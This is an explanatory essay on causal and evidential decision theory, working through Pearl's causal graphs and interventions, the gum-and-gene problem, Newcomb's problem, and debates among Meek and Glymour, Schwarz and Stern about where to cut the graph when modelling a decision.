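# Where to cut the causal graph when modelling a decision: at the decision itself or at its earlier causes

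## Causal graphs, surgery and two test problems

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the option whose causal effects are best in expectation. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), holds that one should choose the option that would be the best news about the outcome. The two agree in most everyday choices, because an act is usually evidence for a result only to the extent that it helps cause it. They can recommend different options when something earlier influences both the act and the outcome. Philosophers have argued about such cases since 1969, when Robert Nozick published the best known of them, Newcomb's problem.

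The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the history of CDT's several formulations. Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) used the probabilities of conditionals of the form "if I were to do this, that would happen". David Lewis (1981) used hypotheses about how the things an agent cares about depend on the agent's acts. Another formulation uses causal graphs, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows from direct causes to effects, with no loops. To work out what would follow from an option, one sets the decision variable to that option, deletes the arrows into that variable, and leaves everything earlier as it was. This deletion is called surgery, or a cut.

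On the usual causal view, the cut belongs at the decision itself. Other theorists hold that when somebody has predicted the agent's choice or copied the agent's way of reasoning, the cut belongs earlier in the graph, at the agent's policy or at the output of the agent's reasoning.

### A graph of a wet pavement

In *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (2014), the computer scientist Judea Pearl illustrates the method with five variables. The season influences whether it rains and whether a garden sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler each influence whether the pavement is wet, which influences whether it is slippery.

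Season → Rain → Wet → Slippery

Season → Sprinkler → Wet

The missing arrows matter as much as the drawn ones. The graph has no arrow from the season to slipperiness, which means assuming that the season affects slipperiness only through the variables in between.

Behind each variable stands a structural equation, a rule that fixes its value from its direct causes (its "parents" in the graph) and an error term, u, which covers whatever the graph leaves out:

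Season := u₁

Rain := f₂(Season, u₂)

Sprinkler := f₃(Season, u₃)

Wet := f₄(Rain, Sprinkler, u₄)

Slippery := f₅(Wet, u₅)

The sign := marks an assignment, as in a programming language. One can rearrange an ordinary equation to solve for any term in it, but a structural equation only runs from the causes on the right to the effect on the left. For example, if an equation makes the wetness of the pavement depend on rain, pouring water on the pavement does not change whether it rains.

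If the error terms are independent of one another, the probability of any full combination of values splits into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents alone. Writing s, r, k, w and l for particular values of season, rain, sprinkler, wetness and slipperiness:

P(s, r, k, w, l) = P(s) P(r | s) P(k | s) P(w | r, k) P(l | w)

Probability theory alone guarantees only a product in which each factor is conditional on every earlier variable. The graph drops some of those conditions, and *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) points out that this makes the graph an empirical claim, which observed frequencies could refute. The independence of the error terms is also an assumption that can fail. Suppose the householder consults a barometer before turning on the sprinkler. Air pressure then influences both the sprinkler and the rain, so their error terms are no longer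 independent. The remedy is to add any such common cause to the graph as a variable, as *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) does for decision problems. A graph that omits a common cause of act and outcome will give wrong answers wherever one cuts it.

### Setting a variable and observing it

An intervention, written do(X=x), sets X to x from outside, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes. In the equations, one strikes out the line for X and writes X := x in its place. Every other line stays as it was. To represent somebody turning the sprinkler on by hand, one replaces the sprinkler's equation with Sprinkler := on. The arrow from season to sprinkler disappears from the graph, and the matching factor disappears from the product:

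P(s, r, w, l | do(Sprinkler = on)) = P(s) P(r | s) P(w | r, Sprinkler = on) P(l | w)

The general rule is the truncated factorisation. If an intervention sets Xⱼ to x, any combination of values in which Xⱼ differs from x has probability zero. The probability of any other combination is the product of P(xᵢ | paᵢ) over every variable except Xⱼ, where paᵢ stands for the values of Xᵢ's parents.

Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, also writes the rule as a division, which differs from ordinary conditioning only in the divisor. Intervening divides the original joint probability by P(xⱼ | paⱼ), the probability of the value given its causes, while conditioning on an observation divides it by P(xⱼ), the overall probability of the value.

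Suppose that half of all days fall in a dry season and half in a wet season. The sprinkler runs on 80% of dry-season days and 10% of wet-season days, and rain falls on 10% of dry-season days and 60% of wet-season days. The chance that a given day is in the dry season with the sprinkler on is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. A passer-by who sees the sprinkler running divides this by 0.45, the overall chance that it is on, and concludes that the season is dry with probability 0.89. This lowers the passer-by's probability of rain from 35% to about 16%. The householder who has just turned the tap instead divides by 0.8, the chance that the sprinkler runs on a dry-season day. This gives the original 0.50 probability of a dry season, so the householder's probability of rain stays at 35%.

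The passer-by reasons from an effect back to its likely cause, but the householder cannot, because the householder turned the sprinkler on and it would be on in any season. Both should expect a wetter pavement than if the sprinkler were off, because wetness is downstream of the sprinkler and the cut leaves the downstream arrows in place.

Probabilities alone do not determine the results of interventions. As Pearl notes, a graph with an arrow from fire to smoke and a graph with the arrow reversed can represent exactly the same joint distribution, but they imply different results if somebody clears the smoke. CDT therefore needs a causal graph or an equivalent, while EDT needs only a probability distribution. Some theorists count this in EDT's favour. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists as one of EDT's advantages that probabilistic independence is much better understood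 than causal independence.

### The formulas of EDT and CDT

The decision node is the variable whose values are the options the agent is comparing. Let a be one of these options, o a possible outcome and u(o) the outcome's utility, a number for how much the agent values it. Both theories tell the agent to pick the option with the highest expected utility, but they weight the outcomes differently:

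EDT: V(a) = Σₒ u(o) P(o | a)

CDT: U(a) = Σₒ u(o) P(o | do(a))

The letters V and U follow Gibbard and Harper, who used V for an act's value as news and U for its efficacy in achieving the agent's goals. If the decision's causes affect the outcome only through the decision, the two probabilities are equal and the theories agree. A common cause of the decision and the outcome can make the probabilities differ and the theories disagree.

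The probabilities in both formulas are the agent's degrees of belief. Sjölander complains, with some justification, that writers on decision theory rarely distinguish these from population frequencies. In the two problems below, the agent knows the stated frequencies and has no other evidence about which group he or she belongs to, so the agent's degrees of belief match the frequencies.

### The gum problem

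In Yudkowsky's version of a much older kind of example, a study finds that people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who do not. A second study finds the reason. Most chewers carry a gene, CGTA, which makes people susceptible to abscesses and also inclines them to chew. Gum itself kills the bacteria responsible. The second study reports these death rates:

| | Chews gum | Does not chew |
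|---|---|---|
| Carries the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Does not carry it | 8% | 11% |

Chewing lowers the risk in both rows. The graph has arrows from gene to chewing, from gene to death, and from chewing to death. Other writers use smoking instead of chewing, with a lesion or gene that causes both smoking and cancer. Yudkowsky avoids that version because smoking really does cause cancer, and knowing this gets in the way of the puzzle.

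To calculate anything one also needs to know how common the gene is and how strongly it affects behaviour. Stipulate that half the population carries it, and that 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers chew. Then 90% of chewers are carriers, against 10% of abstainers. Conditioning on the act gives:

P(death | chew) = 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 80.9%

P(death | abstain) = 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.11 = 19.8%

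Cutting at the act removes the arrow from gene to chewing. The agent's probability of carrying the gene then stays at one half under either option:

P(death | do(chew)) = 0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 48.5%

P(death | do(abstain)) = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 55%

The death rates in the four lines come from the same table, and only the weights on them change. An agent who cares about nothing except survival will abstain if he or she conditions, and chew if he or she cuts at the act. (A cut at the gene, by contrast, would compare being a carrier with not being one, which is not among the agent's options.)

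The causal answer does not depend on the assumption that half the population carries the gene. Chewing saves ten carriers in a hundred and three non-carriers in a hundred, so if the agent's probability of carrying the gene is g, the cut favours chewing by 3 + 7g percentage points, which is always at least three. Conditioning reverses the order because it compares a group of mostly carriers with a group of mostly non-carriers. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

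Most people side with CDT on this problem. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) reports apparently universal agreement that CDT gives the right answer in the smoking version, provided that the lesion works by affecting the desire to smoke. The reasoning for abstaining seems odd because, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* observes, on EDT it should make no difference to the agent whether smoking causes cancer or merely indicates a predisposition to it.

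Defenders of EDT reply with what philosophers call the tickle defence. If the gene works through a craving, an agent who notices the craving already has evidence of carrying the gene, and chewing adds no more. For an agent who knows from the craving that they are a carrier, conditioning gives 89% for chewing and 99% for abstaining, so EDT also favours the gum. This defence depends on agents knowing their own desires and acting on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several critics, including Lewis, who doubt that EDT gives the right advice to agents who do not meet this condition.

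### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the second problem. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, state it with a fallible predictor. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already guessed the agent's choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if the guess was one-boxing. The predictor has since left.

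| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A simple graph for the problem starts with the agent's disposition, the state of mind that the predictor studied. One arrow runs from the disposition to the prediction, and another from the prediction to the contents of the opaque box. A separate arrow runs from the disposition to the agent's choice. The contents and the choice together determine the payoff. The disposition is therefore a common cause, like the gene in the gum problem.

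Take the 99% to hold for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, and let utility equal dollars. For an agent who conditions on the act, one-boxing is strong evidence of a full box and two-boxing is strong evidence of an empty one:

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT favours one box by $979,000.

A cut at the act deletes the arrow from disposition to choice. The contents of the box are not downstream of the choice, so their probability is the same whichever option the agent considers. Call the probability that the box is full q:

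U(one box) = q × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out ahead by exactly $1,000, and q drops out of the comparison. An agent who is nearly sure of two-boxing, and so sets q at 0.01, compares $10,000 with $11,000. One who expects to one-box, and so sets q at 0.99, compares $990,000 with $991,000. The predictor's accuracy affects how much the agent should expect to win, but it has no bearing on which option this calculation ranks first. (A cut further upstream, at the disposition itself, favours one-boxing.)

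The calculations parallel those for the gum. In each case, a fact settled before the act largely determines how well the agent fares, the act is evidence about that fact, and one option is modestly better whatever that fact is. Yudkowsky and Soares highlight the parallel by giving their smoking problem the same stakes, with smoking worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer worth $1,000,000. Gibbard and Harper held that the two kinds of problem have the same structure.

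People judge the two problems differently. Hardly anybody defends giving up the gum, whereas in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one. In a passage Yudkowsky quotes, Nozick, who leaned towards two boxes, asked one-boxers what difference between the cases justifies taking the option that is better in every state in one case but passing it up in the other. He added that two-boxers should not take much comfort if one-boxers had no answer, since two-boxers would then have to explain why one case seems so clear and the other does not.

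## Treating a choice as an intervention

A householder who turns on the sprinkler by hand is outside the system of seasons and rain, so it is easy to see why the arrow from season to sprinkler should be deleted. It is less clear that an agent facing Newcomb's problem is outside the system being modelled, because the choice comes from the disposition that the predictor has studied. Whether the causal calculation should still delete the arrow from disposition to choice depends on what an intervention is and whether a person's own choice can be one.

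### Acts and actions

In chapter 4 of *Causality* (2009), "Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects", Pearl distinguishes two views of the same behaviour, as an act and as an action. An act is what an observer sees. It has causes, such as the person's beliefs and circumstances, so the observer can predict it and treat it as evidence about those causes. An action is an option that the person is still considering, comparing its consequences with those of other options. Because it has not happened yet, it is not yet evidence of anything.

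A doctor who sees a patient unwrap a stick of gum should think it more likely that the patient carries the CGTA gene. On Pearl's view, a patient deciding whether to chew should ignore that inference. In the lecture slides *Simpson's Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will*, Pearl states the rule in verse, saying that people deciding whether to act should never use the evidence the act would give about their motives. The rule does not require choices to be uncaused. In the same slides, Pearl describes free will as a software illusion and asks what computational use the illusion has.

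A choice can depend on a calculation about that same choice without vicious circularity because, as Sjölander explains, the agent calculates with a model that exists before the choice and helps to cause it. But a defender of EDT can still ask why the patient, while deciding, should ignore something they will have good reason to believe a minute later. Pearl's verse states a rule without arguing for it, though his technical work clarifies what the rule assumes.

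### The intervention as an extra variable

Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, a paper that dates from 1994, represents the intervention itself as a variable. One adds to the graph a new variable F, with an arrow into the variable X that somebody might set. F can be idle, in which case X responds to its usual causes with the usual probabilities. Otherwise F takes a value do(x), and X then equals x whatever its other causes are doing:

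P(X = x | pa, F = idle) = P(X = x | pa)

P(X = x | pa, F = do(x)) = 1

P(X = x | pa, F = do(x′)) = 0, for any x′ other than x

In the pavement example, the sprinkler now has two parents:

Season → Sprinkler ← F

The joint distribution gains a factor for F, and the sprinkler's own factor now depends on F as well as on the season:

P(F) P(s) P(r | s) P(k | s, F) P(w | r, k) P(l | w)

Conditioning on F = do(on) in the ordinary way means dividing by the probability that F = do(on), which cancels the first factor, the prior probability of F. The sprinkler's factor becomes 1 when the sprinkler is on and 0 when it is off. The result is the truncated factorisation for do(Sprinkler = on), the same product that surgery gives. It therefore does not depend on how often people intervene, provided that they sometimes do.

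With the figures used earlier, conditioning on F = do(on) leaves the probability of a dry season at 0.50, while seeing the sprinkler on when F is idle raises it to 0.89. A passer-by who does not know how the sprinkler came to be on should assign a probability between these two. Suppose the householder turns it on by hand on one day in ten, regardless of the season. The overall chance that it is on is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.505. The chance that it is on and the season is dry is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.41, so the passer-by's probability of a dry season is 0.41 / 0.505, or about 0.81.

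With the extra variable F, one can get the results of surgery by conditioning on the right event. Instead of deleting an arrow, one assumes that F and the season are independent, with nothing in the graph influencing both.

### What an intervention has to be like

The construction only works if F is the right kind of variable. The philosopher James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) gives four conditions for I to be an intervention variable for X with respect to an outcome Y:

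1. I causes X.
2. I acts as a switch. For some values of I, X depends on I alone and ignores its other causes.
3. Every chain of arrows from I to Y passes through X.
4. I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that influences Y by a route that does not pass through X.

The third condition matters most for decisions. Suppose researchers test a drug by giving it to patients in a quiet clinic while the untreated patients stay at home. Being assigned the drug then also brings rest, which might explain a difference in recovery. The fourth condition rules out letting a doctor pick the fitter patients for treatment. Assigning patients by coin toss avoids the doctor's bias, and giving the untreated patients a placebo in the same clinic removes the difference in rest.

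None of the four conditions requires I to be uncaused. For example, the force of somebody's thumb and the resistance of the air determine how a coin lands. A variable has no parents in a causal graph when the graph leaves out its causes, and leaving out a cause is safe if it influences only one of the variables shown. The thumb does not influence the patients' health, so the graph can show the coin with no arrows into it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in the blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, gives the example of people who take a substance because a trial pays them to. The payment has ordinary causes, but it is independent of the concern for health that leads other people to take the same substance.

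The same holds for decisions. *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (2014) describes an action as a somewhat contradictory variable, because it is statistically independent yet produced by the subject's own decision processes. A determinist can therefore accept that a choice is an intervention when the process that settles it is independent of the outcome's other causes.

This gives a possible answer to Nozick's question about what separates the gum problem from Newcomb's. Someone who chews gum after reading the second study is much like a patient whom the coin has assigned to treatment, as long as the gene doesn't influence how people respond to medical studies. The corresponding independence is less plausible in Newcomb's problem, because the agent's reasoning settles the choice there, and a predictor with a 99% success rate has presumably studied whatever makes people reason as they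 do.

### One norm and two views of choosing

Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, used these tools to argue that defenders of CDT and EDT need not disagree about any norm of rational choice. Both can maximise expected utility with ordinary conditional probabilities, as EDT recommends. They differ over whether to condition on an event E, such as taking one box, or on an action I that brings E about.

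In Newcomb's problem, F enters the graph with an arrow into the choice. Conditioning on the choice favours one-boxing, as before. Conditioning on F = do(one box) or F = do(both boxes) gives no evidence about the agent's disposition, so the probability of a full box stays the same and two-boxing has the higher expected payoff. This follows from the causal Markov condition, an axiom of causal modelling under which each variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything except its effects. F has no causes in the graph and does not affect the contents of the box, so the two are independent.

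For Meek and Glymour, the right recommendation depends on "what one believes about the causal character of a context of decision". They did not say that choices are always interventions, or that they never are. Pearl, by contrast, holds that agents should represent themselves as intervening in every genuine decision, as Reuben Stern (2016) reports in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*. Pearl avoids the name "causal decision theory" because he doesn't want to suggest that a non-causal theory could guide a decision.

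The proposal is attractive because it turns a stalemate about rationality into a question about causes, on which evidence might bear, and because it explains how somebody could reasonably chew the gum and take one box. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, doubts that the theories are so close even in ordinary cases. Suppose a patient will probably recover if left alone, and the two available drugs would both do harm. Leaving the patient alone is best, and it has no influence on the recovery. EDT has trouble representing this reason, because the overall probability of recovery is an average of its probabilities given each option, so an option that leaves it unchanged can never do better than all the others. EDT can therefore recommend inaction only if it treats inaction as raising the probability of recovery. It still reaches the right verdict here, so Vassend's complaint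 concerns the inferences EDT can capture and not only the acts it recommends.

### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz raises three problems for Meek and Glymour's proposal. The first is that a suitable intervention may not exist. The predictor in Newcomb's problem is fallible. This could be because the agent's disposition leaves the choice partly open, or because the disposition fixes the choice completely but the predictor detects that disposition imperfectly. In the second case, no other cause of the choice could serve as F, yet the agent still has to decide which boxes to take. Schwarz notes that hardly anyone believes robots have the kind of freedom that would escape such causes, but robots face decisions too.

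Another difficulty is that an intervention in the technical sense need not be anything the agent does. Suppose random electromagnetic fluctuations in the muscles sometimes make people reach for one box. These fluctuations meet the formal requirements, since they influence the choice and are independent of the disposition. But the agent doesn't control them, and it would be absurd to evaluate one-boxing by asking what to expect if one's arm twitched.

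Schwarz's third objection, which he credits to Stern, is mathematical. The causal Markov condition concerns objective chances, whereas an agent decides with degrees of belief, and two variables can be independent in the one sense and correlated in the other. Let I be an intervention that brings about some act, and let O be a welcome outcome that the act does not influence. The agent is undecided between two hypotheses. Under H₁, I and O each have a chance of 0.9, and under H₂ they each have a chance of 0.1. They are independent under both. If the agent gives each hypothesis a probability of one half, then:

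P(O) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

P(H₁ | I) = (0.9 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.9

P(O | I) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The intervention is good news about O because it is evidence for H₁. An agent who followed Meek and Glymour's recipe would perform the act for the sake of this news, despite being certain that the act makes no difference to O. This seems to refute the claim that conditioning on interventions always reproduces CDT.

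The usual remedy is to calculate within each causal hypothesis separately, and then to average the results using the agent's present degrees of belief in the hypotheses. Writing K for a causal hypothesis:

U(a) = Σ_K P(K) Σₒ u(o) P(o | do(a), K)

In the example, H₁ and H₂ now each keep a weight of one half whichever act the agent considers, so the probability of O stays at 0.5. This approach is Stern's interventionist decision theory, which resembles the much older proposals of Lewis and of Brian Skyrms.

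Schwarz argues that the do() in this formula is redundant. When the agent chooses between the boxes, the contents are no longer a matter of chance, so "the box is full" and "the box is empty" can naturally be treated as separate hypotheses. Within each hypothesis, ordinary conditioning on the act gives two-boxing a $1,000 advantage, and averaging over the hypotheses preserves it, so the agent doesn't need to consider whether interventions are available.

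This simplification is elegant, but it still makes the cut implicitly. Fixing the contents before varying the act, and weighting them by probabilities that do not depend on the act, has the effect that deleting the arrow into the choice was meant to have. Anyone who thinks the cut belongs further upstream will object to that list of hypotheses for the same reason they object to deleting the arrow.

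Stern later tried to rescue the original proposal by exploring, in *The Chances of Choices*, the idea that every option must have the same chance just before a genuine choice. H₁ and H₂ would then have to agree about the chance of I, so I would be no evidence for either of them and the probability of O would remain at 0.5. This is a demanding view of choice, since people usually come to decisions already inclined by upbringing and personality, and Stern does not claim to have shown that it is true. Meek and Glymour's argument has a separate gap when the agent already has evidence from downstream of the choice, as in the crystal-ball cases that Christopher Hitchcock and Stern discuss.

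### Agents who cannot intervene or are unsure

Pearl holds that deliberators should always regard themselves as intervening. Stern (2016) argues that this is false, starting with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor cannot be wrong. If anything other than the agent's earlier behaviour could determine the choice, the prediction could be wrong. The case rules that out by stipulation, so the agent should conclude that an intervention on the choice is impossible. It is then sensible to condition on the choice, which gives $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking two.

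The argument does not require a perfect predictor. Suppose the predictor is right 95% of the time and its errors are due to irreducible chance, with no hidden cause for an agent to exploit. Every act then has a 95% chance of matching its prediction, so one-boxing has an expected payoff of $950,000 and two-boxing $51,000. Or suppose the predictor errs only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. These errors have a cause, but the agent does not control it and so cannot bring about an error by choosing one way or the other.

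Some two-boxers reply that an agent who cannot intervene has no decision to make. Stern answers with an argument from the philosopher Michael Dummett. Agents don't know which option they will take, and they will take whichever one they decide on, so they still have something to deliberate about even if earlier events have already fixed the result. Stern sets out a subtler version of the two-boxers' reply in *The Chances of Choices*. On this version, the norms of rationality apply only to genuine choices, so agents should set aside the possibility that they are not intervening and choose on the assumption that they are. This is consistent, but agents in Newcomb's problem would have to ignore what may be by far the most likely account of their situation.

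Other agents should be unsure whether they are intervening. Stern imagines a hundred people facing the predictor. Ten of them, without knowing it, temporarily have free will that no earlier cause constrains. The predictor does no better than chance on those ten and is right about everyone else. Each person should therefore be about 10% confident that they are intervening.

An obvious rule for such people is to average the two theories. If C is the agent's probability of intervening:

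U(a) = C Σₒ u(o) P(o | do(a)) + (1 − C) Σₒ u(o) P(o | a)

If a predictor is right 95% of the time about people who do not intervene, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for someone who intervenes, while one-boxing is worth $899,000 more for someone who does not. The averaging rule therefore recommends two boxes only if C is greater than 899/900, or about 99.9%, so with these stakes even a slight doubt about whether one is intervening favours one box.

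Stern rejects the averaging rule, however, because an agent can fail to intervene in different ways. In Stern's example, Moriah is thinking of dyeing her skin yellow for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes yellowish skin and fatigue. A weird obsession with Halloween causes children to have yellowish skin and to be ostracised at school. Moriah knows that iron deficiency has no influence on her intention to dye her skin, but she suspects that a Halloween obsession might.

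Suppose the costume is worth 5 units to Moriah, and fatigue and ostracism are each worth -20. Children with yellowish skin are 50 percentage points more likely than others to suffer from fatigue and 20 points more likely to be ostracised. Moriah thinks it equally likely that her intention is an intervention and that an obsession has influenced it. In the second case, the averaging rule includes both correlations, so it subtracts 10 units for fatigue even though she knows that her intention is not a sign of iron deficiency.

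Stern's generalised rule evaluates the intention to act instead of the act. K again stands for a causal hypothesis, and iₐ is the intention to do a:

U(a) = Σ_K P(K) V(I = iₐ, K)

V is the value of having that intention if K is true, and the calculation includes whatever the intention is evidence for under K. Suppose that, if an obsession is influencing her, the intention to dye her skin raises the probability of ostracism by 20 percentage points. The table shows the net benefit of dyeing under each rule.

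| | Intention is an intervention | Obsession influences intention | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging rule | +5 | 5 − 10 − 4 = −9 | −2 |
| Generalised rule | +5 | 5 − 4 = +1 | +3 |

Moriah should leave her skin alone under the averaging rule but dye it under the generalised rule. The generalised rule keeps the correlation that might run through her intention and drops the one she knows does not. It also avoids the problem of the 0.82, because the weights P(K) are the same for every option.

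Stern finds further support in an example from Andy Egan (2007). An agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. The agent would like a world without psychopaths but does not want to die, and believes that only a psychopath would press the button. Most philosophers think the agent should not press it. Cutting the graph at the choice leaves the agent's probability of being a psychopath unchanged, so pressing is recommended if that probability is low enough. Under Stern's rule, the intention to press is evidence that the agent is a psychopath, so the agent refrains.

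The rule is much less appealing in the gum problem. Suppose the agent thinks the gene might influence the intention to chew, and that if it does, the intention is as strong a sign of the gene as chewing itself. With the earlier figures, chewing lowers the probability of death by 6.5 percentage points if the intention is an intervention, and raises it by 61.1 points if it is not. Under the rule, the agent should therefore chew only if more than about 90% confident that the intention is an intervention. Few people could honestly claim to be that sure where their intentions come from, so under the rule they would often have to give up a protective gum. Stern accepts the parallel result about smoking, and argues that if the gene does influence the intention, choosing to smoke does raise the objective probability of cancer.

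Schwarz's treatment of Newcomb's problem suggests the reply that, by the time of the choice, the agent either has the gene or lacks it. If those are the two causal hypotheses, chewing lowers the risk of death under both, and the agent can ignore where the intention came from. This treatment differs from Stern's on how much of the settled past a causal hypothesis should include. Under Stern's rule the intention remains evidence about the gene, whereas separate hypotheses for carriers and non-carriers hold the gene fixed. The near-universal judgement that one should chew the gum favours holding such facts fixed, while the common judgement about Egan's button counts against it.

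### How people regard their own choices

The psychologists York Hagmayer and Steven Sloman (2009), in *Decision Makers Conceive of Their Choices as Interventions*, tested whether people reason as Pearl recommends. They proposed that people decide using a causal model of their situation and treat their own choice as an intervention on it. In the first two of their four experiments, participants based their choices on the causal structure behind a scenario rather than on the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. In the other two, participants treated choices and interventions similarly, and the results suggested that they used causal models to infer what outcomes to expect.

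These results fit the common verdict on the gum problem, and they count against the idea that philosophers invented the causal way of deciding. We can infer less from them about Newcomb's problem, on which even the philosophers in the 2020 survey were divided. People may also mistake a choice for an intervention, because they may not notice that their genes have shaped their intention. Hagmayer and Sloman themselves discuss cases in which causal reasoning about choices goes wrong, such as self-deception, in which a person can end up choosing an act for the flattering evidence it provides.

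## The possible places for the cut, and when the place matters

Someone who chews a stick of gum does so because of a choice, and the choice has causes that go back indefinitely. A simplified chain of them might look like this:

Remote past → Genes and upbringing → Disposition → Beliefs and desires → Intention → Choice → Bodily movement → Outcome

A disposition is a standing tendency to choose in a certain way. A policy, a rule that assigns an act to each thing the agent might observe, has the same place in the causal chain. An intention is a plan the agent forms some time before acting, and the choice settles what the agent does when the time comes. In many everyday acts, the agent forms the intention and makes the choice at the same time.

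One could make the cut at any of these variables by setting it to a value that leads to chewing. A cut lets everything downstream of the chosen variable vary and keeps everything else fixed. "Fixed" means that a fact has the same probability whichever value one sets, since the agent may not know the fact itself. Each row in the table below also keeps fixed whatever the rows above it keep fixed.

| Place of the cut | What stays fixed | What varies |
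|---|---|---|
| Remote past | Only what happened earlier still | Nearly everything since, including whether anybody sells gum |
| Genes and upbringing | The parents' lives and the wider world | Susceptibility to disease, temperament, and whatever follows from them |
| Disposition or policy | Genes and upbringing | How the agent tends to choose, what others have learned about that tendency, and every act it governs |
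| Beliefs and desires | The disposition | The craving or opinion of the moment, and any effect it has on the body |
| Intention | Beliefs and desires | The plan, other people's knowledge of the plan, and usually the act |
| Choice | Any earlier plan | The act and its effects |
| Bodily movement | The choice, and any effects it has apart from the movement | The movement and its effects |

The textbook chapter *Intervention* has a similar chain, running from physiology through character to behaviour. It suggests that control comes in degrees, and that people have less control over their physiology than over their behaviour at a given moment. On its account, CDT cuts at the behaviour end, EDT makes no cut, and functional decision theory (FDT) cuts furthest upstream. FDT is the view that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. *Characterising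 Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) also gives the agent's policy and decision separate nodes, and represents the three theories as different operations on the same graph.

Degrees of control help explain why a late cut seems natural, but whether moving the cut would change the answer depends on the arrows in the graph.

### When the place makes no difference

Some upstream cuts are harmless. Suppose a coin toss assigns treatment in a drug trial, heads always leads to the drug, and the coin affects health only through the treatment. Setting the coin to heads then gives the same expected recovery as setting the treatment to the drug.

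To state this generally, let C be an earlier cause, A the act, and U the utility of the outcome, treated here as one more variable in the graph. Two conditions together guarantee that a cut at C gives the same expected utility as a cut at A:

- **Settling.** Setting C to c makes A take the value a, whatever the other circumstances.
- **No bypassing path.** Every chain of arrows from C to U passes through A.

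If both hold, then:

E[U | do(C=c)] = E[U | do(A=a)]

The proof takes one set of circumstances at a time. Let e be a full list of values for the error terms, so that e and the structural equations together determine every variable. Let U_c(e) be the utility in circumstances e when an intervention sets C to c, U_a(e) the utility when an intervention sets A to a, and U_{c,a}(e) the utility when interventions set both.

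1. U_c(e) = U_{c,a}(e). By the settling condition, setting C to c has already given A the value a. Forcing A to take the value it has anyway changes nothing else.
2. U_{c,a}(e) = U_a(e). With A held at a, the arrows offer no remaining route from C to U, so it makes no difference whether one also sets C.
3. Therefore U_c(e) = U_a(e) in all circumstances. Averaging over them gives Σₑ P(e) U_c(e) = Σₑ P(e) U_a(e), which is the result.

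The weights P(e) are the same on both sides because an intervention leaves the error terms alone.

In *Counterfactual Graphical Models*, Correa and Bareinboim (2024) prove general versions of the first two steps, which they call consistency and exclusion. The first step does not depend on graphs. It is an instance of a property called composition, which also holds in Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, according to *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (1998). In Lewis's theory, one considers the closest possible world in which the supposition is true.

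The settling condition requires C to produce the act in every circumstance to which the agent gives nonzero probability. Comparing all the options also requires a value of C for each one. If C is a gene that a person either has or lacks, and the person has three options, a cut at the gene leaves at least one option unassessed.

The path condition concerns only the arrows leading out of C, so C may have any causes, and something else may influence both the act and the outcome. But the result applies to setting C, not to observing it, because an observed value of C may be evidence about C's own causes.

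The intervention variable F from the previous section, which Stern also uses in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, meets both conditions by design. One can therefore safely cut there, even though F is upstream of the decision.

The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A bypassing path might help the agent in some circumstances and do equal harm in others, leaving the expected utility unchanged. A bypassing effect that is small compared with the effects of the act will change the expected utilities but not their order, which is enough for an agent who only wants to know which option is best. But both cases depend on the particular numbers, and one has to do the calculation at the act to identify them.

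### A cause with its own route to the outcome

In the gum problem the CGTA gene makes people susceptible to abscesses whether or not they chew, so it has a bypassing path to death. It also fails to settle the act, since 10% of carriers abstain and 10% of non-carriers chew. With the same figures as before, a cut at the gene gives:

P(death | do(gene)) = 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 90.0%

P(death | do(no gene)) = 0.1 × 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.11 = 10.7%

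Chewing gum lowers the death rate both for people with the gene and for people without it. Anyone who used "gene" as a stand-in for "chew" would still conclude that chewing is disastrous, because they would blame the gum for harm that the gene causes by means other than chewing.

To separate the two contributions, imagine that somebody acquires the gene but goes on chewing as rarely as non-carriers do. Correa and Bareinboim call this kind of supposition a nested counterfactual, because it sets one variable to the value it would have had under a different intervention. The probability of death would be:

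0.1 × 0.89 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 98.0%

The gene's own effect therefore raises the risk from 10.7% to 98.0%, and the extra chewing it causes then lowers the risk to 90.0%. The gum lowers the risk by eight percentage points, even though the comparison seems to count heavily against it.

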